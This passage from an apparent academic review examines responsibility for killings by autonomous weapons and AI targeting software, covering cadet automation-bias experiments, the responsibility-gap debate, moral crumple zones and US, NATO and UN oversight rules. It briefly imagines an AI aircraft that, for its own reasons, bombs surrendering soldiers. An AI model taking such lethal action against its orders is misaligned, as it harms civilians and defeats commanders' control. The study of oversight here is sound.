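It is hard to say how much of this was due to the advice, because the study had no group that answered the question three times without it, and some people will reconsider a terrible choice whenever someone asks them to. The two messages also always came in the same order. No commander could lawfully sacrifice a civilian population to save soldiers, so the dilemma tests moral intuitions more than military judgement.

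In a written explanation, one cadet with a robot adviser said, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others made similar remarks, but the group as a whole changed its choices as much as the group with a human adviser. Very few cadets said they were just following the assistant, and most explained their choices by the number of deaths or the innocence of civilians. If this is typical, a machine can influence people who believe they decided for themselves, and such people would have little reason to feel less responsible. The advice may therefore have influenced the cadets without making them feel less responsible, but Tossell and colleagues did not ask how responsible anyone felt.

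### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each experiment asked people to do.

| Experiment | What cadets could check for themselves | Did advice change their decisions? | Did they feel less responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salatino and colleagues | Where the allies were, and the odds with some arithmetic | Slightly | Yes |
| Dobos and colleagues | The person and the object, on video | Not detectably | Not reported |
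| Kahn and colleagues | The aircraft's shape, briefly | Sometimes, less than the public's | Not reported |
| Tossell and colleagues | Nothing, since the question was moral | In about half of cases | Not reported |

Cadets seem to ignore software when they can see the answer themselves and to be influenced by it when they can't. They can see a rifle on a screen, so a label adds little, but they can't tell by looking how many soldiers' lives a civilian's life is worth. This pattern is plausible, though it rests on four experiments that also differ in many other ways. It is discouraging for commanders because headquarters mostly use software for questions that officers can't answer by watching the video. In the cellar strike, for example, the software's estimate of two casualties concerned people nobody could see.

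The tasks also differed in how often the machine was right. Salatino and colleagues gave cadets an error-free calculator, while the Australian cadets were explicitly warned about errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. An officer in the field might see a good system succeed hundreds of times before it fails, so it could produce more deference than these short experiments suggest.

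The studies also differ in their stakes. The shocks hurt a person sitting across the table, whom the participant had met and would later trade places with. The grey squares on the radar grid represented allied soldiers, whose deaths may trouble a cadet differently from civilians' deaths. The war dilemma involved millions of deaths but no identifiable victims. Nobody knows whether felt responsibility grows with the number of dead, stays the same or shrinks, and none of these studies varied the number in a way that could show which.

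Results also depend on the measure used. In every experiment here that reported responsibility ratings for these conditions, the ratings fell under orders and fell again with machine help. Interval estimates also pointed to weaker agency under orders, at least among civilians and senior cadets, but results with machines are mixed. Salatino and colleagues found no change in these estimates with more machine support, although an earlier flight-simulator study by Bruno Berberian and his colleagues had found that agency declined as automation increased. Salatino and colleagues suggest that interval estimates reflect a quick sense of having moved, while ratings reflect a considered judgement about oneself. If so, ratings are the measure that matters for felt responsibility, even though people may give answers that flatter themselves.

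### Feeling responsible for a death

None of these experiments tested a commander after real deaths. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that caused deaths, and armies rarely let outsiders question officers while an inquiry is open. Interval estimation could not help in any case. Tricoche and colleagues note that agency has less influence on judgements of time when an outcome comes more than about four seconds after the act. The commander in the cellar strike waits much longer than that for the bomb to land, and perhaps days to hear about the family.

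The participants also had less to lose than a real commander. Cadets don't face a court martial for a wrong answer on a laptop, and no relatives of the dead will ask them for an explanation. A commander may be more eager to accept the software's estimate because she has more guilt to escape, or she may check it more carefully because her name is on the order. The experiments don't show which is more likely, and her experience of past strikes might also affect how she treats the estimate.

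Some of the gaps in this research would be fairly easy to fill. The experiments that asked people how responsible they felt used a task whose rules and risks participants knew in advance. None tested how people feel when they approve a strike expected to kill two people and learn the next day that it killed nine. Researchers could test this in a military exercise with invented casualties, telling half the officers that the estimate of two was right and the other half that a family in the cellar had also died, bringing the toll to nine. Both groups would have decided equally well, so any difference in how responsible they felt would come from the outcome alone. Researchers could then repeat the exercise with software supplying the estimate, to see whether the officers who were told of nine deaths blamed themselves less.

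## Who answers when the weapon selects the target

International law treats the commander who launched the loitering munition as having attacked the clinic, though a court would probably acquit her. Sparrow (2007) described a deeper problem in *Killer Robots*, arguing that a sufficiently capable weapon could kill people and leave nobody who could fairly be held responsible. Much of the later writing on the responsibility gap in war defends or tries to answer this argument.

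### The argument for a gap

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. It has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, and a human pilot who acted on them would face a war crimes charge. He asks whom to put on trial, and his argument runs as follows:

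1. An army may use a weapon only if it is possible to hold somebody justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible for those choices either, because her orders influenced the weapon without determining what it did.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
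5. Armies may therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He thinks an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. He accepts that every war includes some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to say who is responsible. He includes anti-personnel mines among these, because nobody decides who will step on them.

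He gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the people who use it anyway take on that risk. And a machine that learns from experience may do things its makers never encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

An army could destroy the machine or even dock its wages, but Sparrow thinks this would count as punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could evoke sympathy. A grieving relative would not accept friction in the machine's gears as punishment. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines to spare soldiers.

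The premise about the commander matters most here. Sparrow accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery. The commander knows that shells sometimes land off target, and she is responsible for the decision to fire. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its targets. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to be held responsible for them.

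On this account, the munition that struck the clinic does not create a responsibility gap. It compared a radio signal with a stored profile, which is much closer to a shell drifting in the wind than to a machine with its own reasons for killing prisoners. The argument is about weapons with something like beliefs and aims, so citing it against every weapon that selects targets is a mistake. The comparison with child soldiers is also doubtful. If a militia leader gave a ten-year-old boy a rifle, most people would blame the leader for the people the boy shot, and the leader's lack of control over the boy would make the leader's conduct worse.

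A larger problem is that the argument uses "responsible" in two senses. The relatives' claim to an answer is a claim to accountability, which does not require fault. But holding the commander responsible is unfair because she is not culpable and might be punished. A blameless commander can satisfy the first premise if it requires only accountability. If the premise requires a culpable person for every death, it is implausible, as Sparrow's own allowance for accidents suggests.

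He could reply that the relatives want to know why the weapon attacked this clinic, while the commander can tell them only why she launched it. The relatives do lose something here, and they lose more as weapons become harder to explain. This is a good reason to insist on weapons whose behaviour somebody can explain, but that requirement falls short of a ban.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) puts more weight on respect than in his earlier work, arguing that autonomous weapons may fail to respect the enemy's humanity. The strongest version of this argument depends on the claim that the robot does the killing, rather than the person who ordered it. People who regard the robot as a tool will reject that claim.

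### Control before the launch

The premise about the commander rests on the assumption that she has no control over whether the weapon inflicts harm, which Himmelreich (2019) denies. On his account, a person controls an outcome, roughly, if it depends on what they do across a range of circumstances. Someone who lets a fierce dog into a playground controls whether children get bitten, although he does not choose which child. Similarly, a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm by deciding whether to launch it.

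The dog is an easy case because harm is almost certain. If a munition attacks the wrong target two times in a hundred, the commander can prevent it from harming anyone by not launching it, but once she launches it she cannot determine whether it hits a clinic. She controls only the risk, which is still something to answer for, though less than control over the deaths would be. The clinic would also be standing if the defence minister had never bought the weapon, so holding people responsible merely because the harm depended on their choices makes too many people responsible. Himmelreich suggests that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Something like that seems necessary to explain why the commander has more to answer for in this strike than the minister.

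Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, gives a much fuller account of how a commander can control a weapon she cannot recall. She sets limits beforehand. Some are physical, since a drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away and one carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Others depend on judgement. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A careful commander would keep it away from building sites, or launch it over farmland only at night, when farmers are indoors and tanks are still in the fields. She could also require more of its sensors to agree before it attacks, or load a list of markings it must never strike.

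Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop. He compares a commander whose weapon still hits a bulldozer to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians could be inside. The soldier controls the grenade, even though he doesn't control who is in the building. Even a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun, and is using it criminally.

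Wood's account convincingly answers the idea that the machine acted and the commander did not. But Wood assumes that armies act in good faith, that users understand the weapon, and that it does not keep learning after launch. Sparrow worried especially about machines that do learn, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Wood's account treats the attack as the commander's own act, which makes her the right person to explain it, but it does not make her culpable when a careful launch goes wrong.

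Wood is more worried about decision-support systems. He calls a weapon "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has decided, and software "will-offloading" if people let it decide for them. A recommendation arrives before the officer has thought about the question and shapes what she thinks next, and if she defers to it, she has stopped making a moral choice. Sparrow raised a similar problem with pilots whose computers turn radar data into icons marked friend or foe. Cadets gave lower responsibility ratings when a machine helped them, which fits this worry but does not show that they had stopped judging for themselves. The contrast is less sharp in practice than Wood's labels suggest, because a commander may use software to choose the area, the hour and the target profile, and she can accept its default settings as thoughtlessly as a recommended target.

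Other writers doubt that anyone needs to find a single responsible person. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke assigns responsibility through the chain of command, which already divides it among people at different levels. On this approach, an investigator would ask who set each of the weapon's limits and who could have changed them.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman uses a real crime to argue that soldiers and their leaders can share responsibility. During a deployment to Iraq that began in 2005, Private Steven Green and other American soldiers raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer al-Janabi. Green also killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had waived his criminal record to let him enlist. Before the murders he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill, and on a form that asked about his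 interests he wrote "None other than killing Iraqis." Schieman holds that Green's leaders were at fault for keeping him on duty, and that this does not reduce Green's guilt. Likewise, a commander is at fault if she sends out a weapon despite evidence that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

Green's case shows how much blame people can deserve for a killing that somebody else carried out, but his leaders had ignored clear warnings. The comparison gives no reason to blame a commander who respected the limits of a weapon that had passed its tests. Schieman expects autonomous weapons to place heavier duties of foresight and competence on the people who use them, so more people could share blame for wrongful killings. One risk of sharing blame is that ten officials who each set one reasonable limit may all be able to say truthfully that the error came from somewhere else.

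### Signing for the weapon in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing write a "blank check", accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever the machines do, even if nobody is careless. Her prior agreement would be enough to make her responsible, even if nothing else connected her with a particular attack. In exchange for the prestige of the office, she would give up part of her freedom without being able to predict what would follow.

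The relatives would at least know whom to ask, though the official might not be able to explain the attack. She can promise to resign or apologise if something goes wrong, but she cannot make herself culpable by signing a document, and an army that imprisoned her for someone else's attack would be punishing an innocent volunteer. Enoch thought that people can take responsibility only for things close enough to their own agency, such as what their young children do. The official's job could bring her close enough to the attacks if it gave her the power to ground the weapons, but without that power she would be little more than a scapegoat.

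In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a version for people more closely involved. According to Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023), they want the designers, developers and users of an autonomous weapon to make a "moral gambit". These people would know that the weapon might do something nobody predicted, and would accept moral responsibility for that as well as for what they intended. To do this, they must be able to understand the weapon and judge how predictable it is, weigh the risks and benefits of each use, and have a procedure for finding and correcting mistakes. Taddeo and Blanchard restrict the gambit to non-lethal uses, so their argument does not support a commander who wants to accept responsibility for lethal weapons in this way.

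Chomanski imagines an official, Jay, who makes the gambit and loses. If Jay faces no consequences, the arrangement loses much of its point, because the prospect of blame is supposed to make people careful. Chomanski thinks Jay would most likely face none. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the US defence secretary left the question of penalties to two senior commanders, who recommended none. One of them, General McKenzie, had already declared himself fully responsible for the strike. Chomanski also quotes Amnesty International's complaint that American military justice depends heavily on soldiers' own accounts and lets commanders block prosecutions.

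His examples are American, and the US military does sometimes impose penalties, as it did after the attack on the Kunduz hospital. The objection would also count against any scheme that relies on armies to judge themselves, including those for ordinary bombs. Still, it shows that the gambit lacks somebody outside the chain of command with the power to hold Jay to his word. Chomanski grants that Jay may suffer from regarding himself as responsible even if the army does nothing, but an army that relied on that suffering would again leave the burden to conscientious people.

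In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Trystan Goetze argued that designers of autonomous systems are "morally entangled" with what they make, and should take responsibility for the harm it does even when they are not to blame. This is close to Enoch's view of parents and young children, whereas Sparrow compared the programmers to parents whose children have grown up. The comparison with young children fits better the more a weapon's behaviour depends on what its makers built into it.

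Unlike a commander, an engineer who helped design the weapon may be able to find out why the munition mistook the clinic's radio for a command post's, and stop the next one from making the same mistake. But she may be one of several hundred people who worked on it, for a company whose lawyers would rather she said nothing. So it would make more sense to give the duty to the company and have it name the people who can explain each part.

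### Could a gap be a good thing?

John Danaher, a legal philosopher in Ireland, has questioned whether people should always want to close the responsibility gap. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argued that some decisions are tragic because every option does some wrong, and that whoever decides bears guilt and blame. Someone facing such a choice can pretend that there is no conflict, accept the burden, or delegate the decision. Delegating to another person only moves the burden, but a machine has no conscience to burden. Danaher concluded that a responsibility gap can sometimes be welcome.

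The commander who broke her promise to the informer faced a tragic choice. Suppose that software, rather than the commander, had sent her soldiers to the next valley under a rule that her headquarters had approved. She might sleep better, and nobody obviously gains if she lies awake. But the informer would still have lost his family, and nobody could tell him that they had weighed his family's lives against the others.

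Danaher's argument is most persuasive when neither option has better reasons behind it, as when a medic with one helicopter seat and two equally urgent casualties could just as well toss a coin. But a commander deciding how much risk to impose on a district full of civilians may find a better answer by thinking longer, such as a narrower target profile or fewer weapons. Sparing her anguish is also separate from sparing her the duty to explain. Headquarters can tell her that the decision was not hers to agonise over and still send the informer someone who can defend the rule.

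### Forty munitions

Suppose the commander releases 40 loitering munitions over a district where an enemy brigade has dispersed. Each has a 2 per cent chance of attacking a civilian object, and the errors are independent. The expected number of errors is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8. The chance that none of the munitions makes an error is 0.98^40, or about 0.446, so the chance of at least one error is about 55 per cent.

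| Civilian objects attacked | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| One | 36% |
| Two | 14% |
| Three or more | 5% |

Some of these objects might be empty barns, but suppose one munition strikes the clinic and kills nine people. Nobody foresaw an attack on that clinic, so the deaths resemble those at the farm hit by a faulty bomb. But the commander knew that an attack on something civilian was more likely than not, which makes the deaths at the clinic closer to those of the caretaker and his wife, which she had accepted in advance. She accepted a risk to everyone in the district, and chance determined who was harmed. Knowing about that risk does not amount to criminal intent, but calling the deaths an accident leaves out her decision to take it.

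The 50 per cent mark has no special importance. The probability of an error is just under half with 34 munitions and just over half with 35, and a commander who releases 34 has nearly as much to explain as one who releases 35. The description of an error also should not depend on how the army divides up the work. If 40 officers release one munition each, each faces only a 2 per cent chance of an error and could honestly call it a freak accident, but the people in the district face the same danger as if one commander had released all 40. Whoever issued the munitions knew the total and accepted the risk, even if none of the 40 officers thought about it.

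The figure of 0.8 also leaves out a great deal if the errors are not independent. In an extreme case, the munitions share a flaw that has a 2 per cent chance of affecting all of them in this district and otherwise affects none. The expected number of errors is still 0.8, but there is now a 2 per cent chance that the munitions attack 40 civilian objects and a 98 per cent chance that they attack none. A commander who suspects such a flaw has reason to release ten munitions first and see what they hit. With independent errors, this precaution would reduce the expected number only if she then cancelled some of the later launches, but with a shared flaw it could prevent 30 of the 40 attacks. If she releases them all at once, she should therefore be ready to explain why.

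Whether she was right to release them depends on the alternatives. If artillery would have hit three civilian buildings on average for the same military result, the munitions were the better choice and she has no reason to feel guilty about using them. If she could have had analysts confirm each target at little extra risk to her troops, but did not because it was late, she is at fault. She is equally at fault even if no munition goes astray, which will happen 45 per cent of the time, so an army that reviews only the launches that kill civilians will miss nearly half of such carelessness.

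Even if the risk was justified, agent-regret is still appropriate. Williams's lorry driver can truthfully tell the parents that he had no reason to expect their child in the road, but the commander knew that something like this would probably happen to somebody. She would have to tell the relatives that and explain why she went ahead, which is harder to say, and to hear, than "it was an accident".

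She might add that the risk to any one household was small, about 1 in 2,500 if the district has 2,000 civilian buildings and each was equally likely to be hit. But the clinic was in more danger than a house with no radio, because the munitions searched for a command post's radio emissions and the clinic needed a radio to call ambulances. She owes it to the people there to say whether anybody looked for places like theirs before she approved the profile.

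The moral gambit would also be demanding if anyone applied it to lethal weapons. On these numbers, if an officer lost her command whenever a munition hit something civilian, she would have a better than even chance of losing it at each launch of this size. Few careful officers would accept those terms, and those who did might be the ones who shared Chomanski's expectation that the army would never enforce the penalty.

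### Detached, guilty or scapegoated?

How a commander will feel and how other people will treat her are empirical questions, separate from what she should answer for. Writers on autonomous weapons make very different predictions about them. One is that she will become detached. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use such systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. He thinks fear of a faster enemy encourages this, because hesitation begins to look dangerous.

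Alexander expects some people to react in the opposite way. He thinks operators may become "morally enmeshed" with their weapons and feel responsible for what the weapons do. He draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued that a tool and its user form a joint agent, so that a chimpanzee and its stick together "reach" the banana. Alexander also describes bomb-disposal soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who named their robots, held something like funerals for them and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. He then imagines a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian while its owner is riding as a passenger. The owner would probably feel responsible, much as Williams's driver does.

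Alexander says the only existing data come from drone crews, who still choose their targets. Soldiers' grief for robots is weak evidence for his view, because being attached to a robot does not mean they would feel guilty for what it did. They might even find it easier to blame, as one can blame a comrade. In a chapter on responsibility in teams of people and AI, Devitt cites work from 2023 suggesting that people feel less responsible when robots seem more human, and use those robots as scapegoats when something goes wrong. The car example is better evidence, but it shows only that some people would feel responsible, not how many or for how long.

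Devitt, an Australian researcher, puts both reactions on one scale. It runs from moral disengagement, in which a person lacks a sense of responsibility, to moral injury, which she associates with an overdeveloped sense of it. Between them is moral engagement, in which the person feels responsible to a reasonable degree. The scale is useful because it treats both extremes as failures that a system's designers could cause. Operators who must watch people closely to protect civilians may become what Devitt calls "extreme moral witnesses", so she suggests using AI to share disturbing footage among a team. That could help them, provided each person still sees enough to notice a child.

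Moral injury does not always belong at the end of the scale, however. A commander whom headquarters deceived about civilians in the district may suffer it without feeling too responsible for anything, and one who skipped a check may suffer it because she judges herself correctly. Devitt also leaves each country and its armed forces to decide how much responsibility is reasonable. And one person can be at both ends of the scale at different times. Alexander quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who thinks that people who kill from a distance may feel detached during their service and confront what they did only long afterwards.

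In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

Devitt illustrates this with the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The software kept reclassifying her. Uber had turned down the car's safety settings because they distracted test drivers, and had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the crash. The driver had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. The driver was at fault, but it was unfair that she alone was held legally accountable.

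Devitt also counts the Kunduz hospital attack as a moral crumple zone, because nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems behind the error. It is only a partial example, since the military disciplined a general as well as the aircrew. The Vincennes is also a partial example, since Admiral Crowe attributed the error to the crew and not to Aegis, but nobody suffered a lasting penalty.

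A supervisor can end up in a crumple zone even when she makes the weapons safer. Suppose she watches the 40 munitions, can veto each attack, and catches half of the errors. The expected number of errors falls to 0.4, and the chance of at least one falls to 33 per cent. If an error still gets through, an investigator has a recording of her failing to stop it, but may have no comparable record of the errors she prevented or of what the engineer did when setting the profile.

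These predictions could all be true of the same officer. She might approve the launch with little thought, take the public blame, and torment herself over it years later. To test each prediction, researchers would have to measure her conduct, her feelings and other people's judgements independently.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Detachment | Officers feel less responsible as the weapon does more, and also take less care over its settings | They feel less responsible but check just as carefully |
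| Moral enmeshment | Officers go on blaming themselves after learning that they could not have prevented the error | Self-blame fades once they learn this |
| Moral crumple zone | Outsiders blame the supervisor about as much when she had two seconds to intervene as when she had a minute | Blame shifts to commanders or designers as her chance to intervene shrinks |

Researchers could test much of this in a military exercise by randomly assigning officers to approve each target, supervise with a veto, or launch weapons they could not recall. The weapons would have to make the same errors in every group. Devitt has written interview questions that would help, including questions about which decision points made people feel responsible and where they felt free to use their own judgement. The interviewers would need to return months later, because an officer who seems detached on the day may not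 remain detached. Separate investigators who did not know how the officers felt could divide the blame among the supervisor, the commander, the designers and headquarters.

Simulated deaths would probably reveal little about lasting guilt. Air-defence crews offer better evidence than drone crews, because some of their systems already identify and engage targets automatically under human supervision. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries misclassified a British jet and an American one as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Researchers could ask the crews whether they blamed themselves, the machine or the people who had told them to trust it. They could then use the system's logs and the official findings to compare the answers with what each person could actually have done.

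## Designing human oversight and accountability

An army buying a weapon that can select its own targets must decide who will supervise it, what that person will see, and what will happen after it kills the wrong people. Governments have written a good deal about supervision but far less about what should happen after such killings, especially when the commander obeyed every rule.

### What official texts require

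The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The level of judgement that suits a warship shooting down missiles may not suit a drone searching for tanks. Requiring judgement is also weaker than requiring control, because a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that she cannot recall.

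The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires commanders and operators to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, as Garamone reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). An officer who neglects any of these duties is at fault. The directive sets no further duty for an officer who fulfilled them all but whose weapon still killed the wrong people.

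In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The deadline for the update was 3 September, and Just Security described it as still pending in late July. The memorandum's accountability clause makes commanders answer for censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy. The memorandum mentions harm to civilians only in its opening section, as something AI can help to minimise.

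*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that an April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

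Allied governments use other terms, and The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, has collected several of them. Britain's terms appear in Joint Service Publication 936, its 2024 rules on military AI, and in an earlier policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*.

| Text | What people must keep | Who must answer | Does it cover answering without fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon | No |
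| White House memorandum, 2026 | The ability to monitor a system and correct it | Commanders and agency heads, for civil liberties and privacy | No |
| British rules and policy | "Appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control" | People with clearly established responsibility for outcomes | Perhaps |
| NATO's principles, 2021 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Somebody with "clear human responsibility" | Not explicitly |
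| UN experts' report, 2026 | The human control and judgement that compliance with the law requires | People, not machines, under principles agreed in 2019 | Not explicitly |

Britain's earlier policy comes closest to covering the commander in the cellar strike. It calls for accountability for the outcomes of AI systems, which include the nine deaths whether or not anyone broke a rule. But it doesn't establish who must explain those deaths, or to whom. NATO's phrase "clear human responsibility" is vaguer, since it could mean that someone is to blame or only that someone must answer questions about what happened.

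### Two more years of talks

The UN experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The experts had already agreed on elements of an instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. Anews reports that the conference told them to keep developing the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form.

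Campaigners had wanted much more. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They feared that armies would start using these weapons routinely while diplomats talked. The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people, and it pointed to a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Some governments hold that existing law is enough. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most support. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews.

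The commander who launches a munition already has legal duties, as opponents of a treaty point out, but those duties let each army decide what is "feasible" and require nothing when deaths are lawful. States have agreed to more than this in the convention's own protocols. Under the amended protocol on mines, no more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120. A later protocol, on unexploded munitions, requires states to record what they fired as far as practicable, and to help victims if they are in a position to do so. Neither of these two duties depends on fault, and the United States has joined that protocol. Including them in a binding instrument on autonomous weapons would do more for the relatives of the people in the clinic than adding another paragraph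 on human judgement.

### A name on the order

Until states agree on rules for accountability, armies have to set their own. Any rule that imposes consequences on an officer also gives people reasons to behave badly. Her superiors may let her take the blame for their decisions, or her unit may hide what happened. She may choose the option that is easiest to defend afterwards, even when another would protect civilians better. If an army rewards officers for expressing remorse, they will learn to express it whether or not they feel it.

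The simplest arrangement is to require one named commander to authorise each release of autonomous weapons. Victims' relatives and investigators then know whom to ask, and the commander knows beforehand that they will ask her. Filler defends this arrangement on the principle that responsibility follows authority, and thinks any accountability gap comes from an institution's choices, not the technology.

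Naming only the commander can also shield everyone else involved from blame. The commander did not choose the target profile, test the sensors or decide how many analysts would work that night. Filler proposes making design compromises, shortcuts and accepted risks traceable to identifiable people as well. The release order could therefore list several people, each beside the one decision they made, with the commander beside the decision to launch. That makes scapegoating harder, provided the commander's job still includes considering all the decisions together.

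Naming a commander as the person responsible may also make her defensive. She could refuse every autonomous weapon and call in artillery, where nobody will ask her to explain an algorithm. Filler argues that this would not keep her innocent. A commander who avoids a more precise weapon to protect herself morally accepts deaths she could have prevented. Her superiors should therefore ask her to justify the artillery as carefully as she would have had to justify the autonomous weapon.

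Many writers on AI ethics would go further and, like Buchan and Tsagourias, apply command responsibility to whoever supervises the weapon. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose adapting that doctrine and the rules on accessories to a crime to cover AI-generated war crimes. In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2024) compared the general idea with psychological research. They concluded that it is sound in theory and that applying it in practice raises significant concerns, but that these concerns alone are no reason to abandon it.

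Command responsibility assumes that a supervisor can notice trouble and do something about it. Her ability to do so depends on how many weapons she watches, for how long, and how often they are wrong, all of which other people decide. In the experiments, cadets also rated themselves less responsible when software helped them. Before an army holds supervisors responsible, its headquarters should show in exercises that ordinary officers in that role catch errors.

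### Limits on targets, area and time

Directive 3000.09 requires some of the advance limits that Wood describes. Autonomous weapons must finish their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or ask for further instructions. Filler thinks most real control comes from such restrictions, because stopping a fast weapon at the last second is often unrealistic. He also thinks a simple weapon whose behaviour people can predict may be ethically better than a more sophisticated one that nobody understands.

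The time limit matters because the commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date. Suppose her staff believe that a survey of civilian locations stays accurate for 30 minutes, but the munitions can search for two hours. They would spend the last 90 minutes searching after her information about civilians had gone out of date. She could set them to shut down after 30 minutes, or have someone repeat the survey while they fly.

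Limits are fairly resistant to scapegoating because the file shows who set them, and an investigator can check them against the weapon's track without asking how anyone felt. The most likely abuse is that commanders will protect themselves by setting loose limits. If a commander authorises "military vehicles, northern district, 24 hours", for example, a munition will almost never break her limits. A reviewer therefore needs to ask why each limit was no tighter, as well as whether the weapon stayed within it.

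Legal reviews of weapons before armies adopt them cannot provide this oversight. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis based on three policy documents and eleven interviews with people in and around the Dutch military, found that thorough advance reviews of autonomous weapons were hardly feasible. The sample is small, but the finding is easy to believe because a reviewer in The Hague cannot know which districts have clinics with radios.

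### Time, information and the power to refuse

The Cove's article describes an officer who receives a recommended target from an ally's software. Analysts she has never met spent sixteen hours on the intelligence, and the screen shows a confidence of 0.94. She has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for her legal adviser, and doesn't know whether her own country's standard applies or the ally's. She improvises some questions and authorises the strike, which goes as planned. She still thinks about it for six months, because she made up the procedure on the spot and it might have been a bad one.

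The author, who claims to have "been in the room", proposes several procedures for units to try. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each. A second officer would have to agree to riskier strikes. The legal adviser would work through five set questions, ending with what the commander would ask if she had ten more seconds.

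These are good questions, but asking and answering five of them in thirty seconds leaves six seconds for each. Reading out the confidence score may also do harm if nobody present knows what it means. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. The figure describes how well the image fits what the model learned in training. The true chance may be far lower in fog, or when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to deceive the sensor. A commander would learn more if told how often the software had been right in this kind of weather against this enemy, or told that nobody knew.

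The article ends with a reminder that officers can refuse. Küsters and Conradie are less hopeful in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, arguing that military oversight often keeps a human in the loop in name only, and that incentives, automation bias and opaque software undermine it. If an officer loses a promotion after refusing three recommendations, she and her colleagues will conclude that the right to refuse is worth little.

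Armies could test whether officers catch errors when they review targeting recommendations. In an exercise, they could insert known errors among the recommendations, much as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, and count how many an officer stops. They should also count the valid targets she rejects, because an officer who refused everything would stop every error. If officers given fifteen seconds to decide catch no more errors than chance would, fifteen seconds is too short for meaningful oversight.

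A supervisor should not be blamed for failing to use a veto that nobody could have used. Such a veto only puts the supervisor in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they could not control. Requiring a second officer also carries a risk, since each may approve more readily believing that the other has checked. The two officers should record their answers separately before comparing them.

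### Records of what she saw

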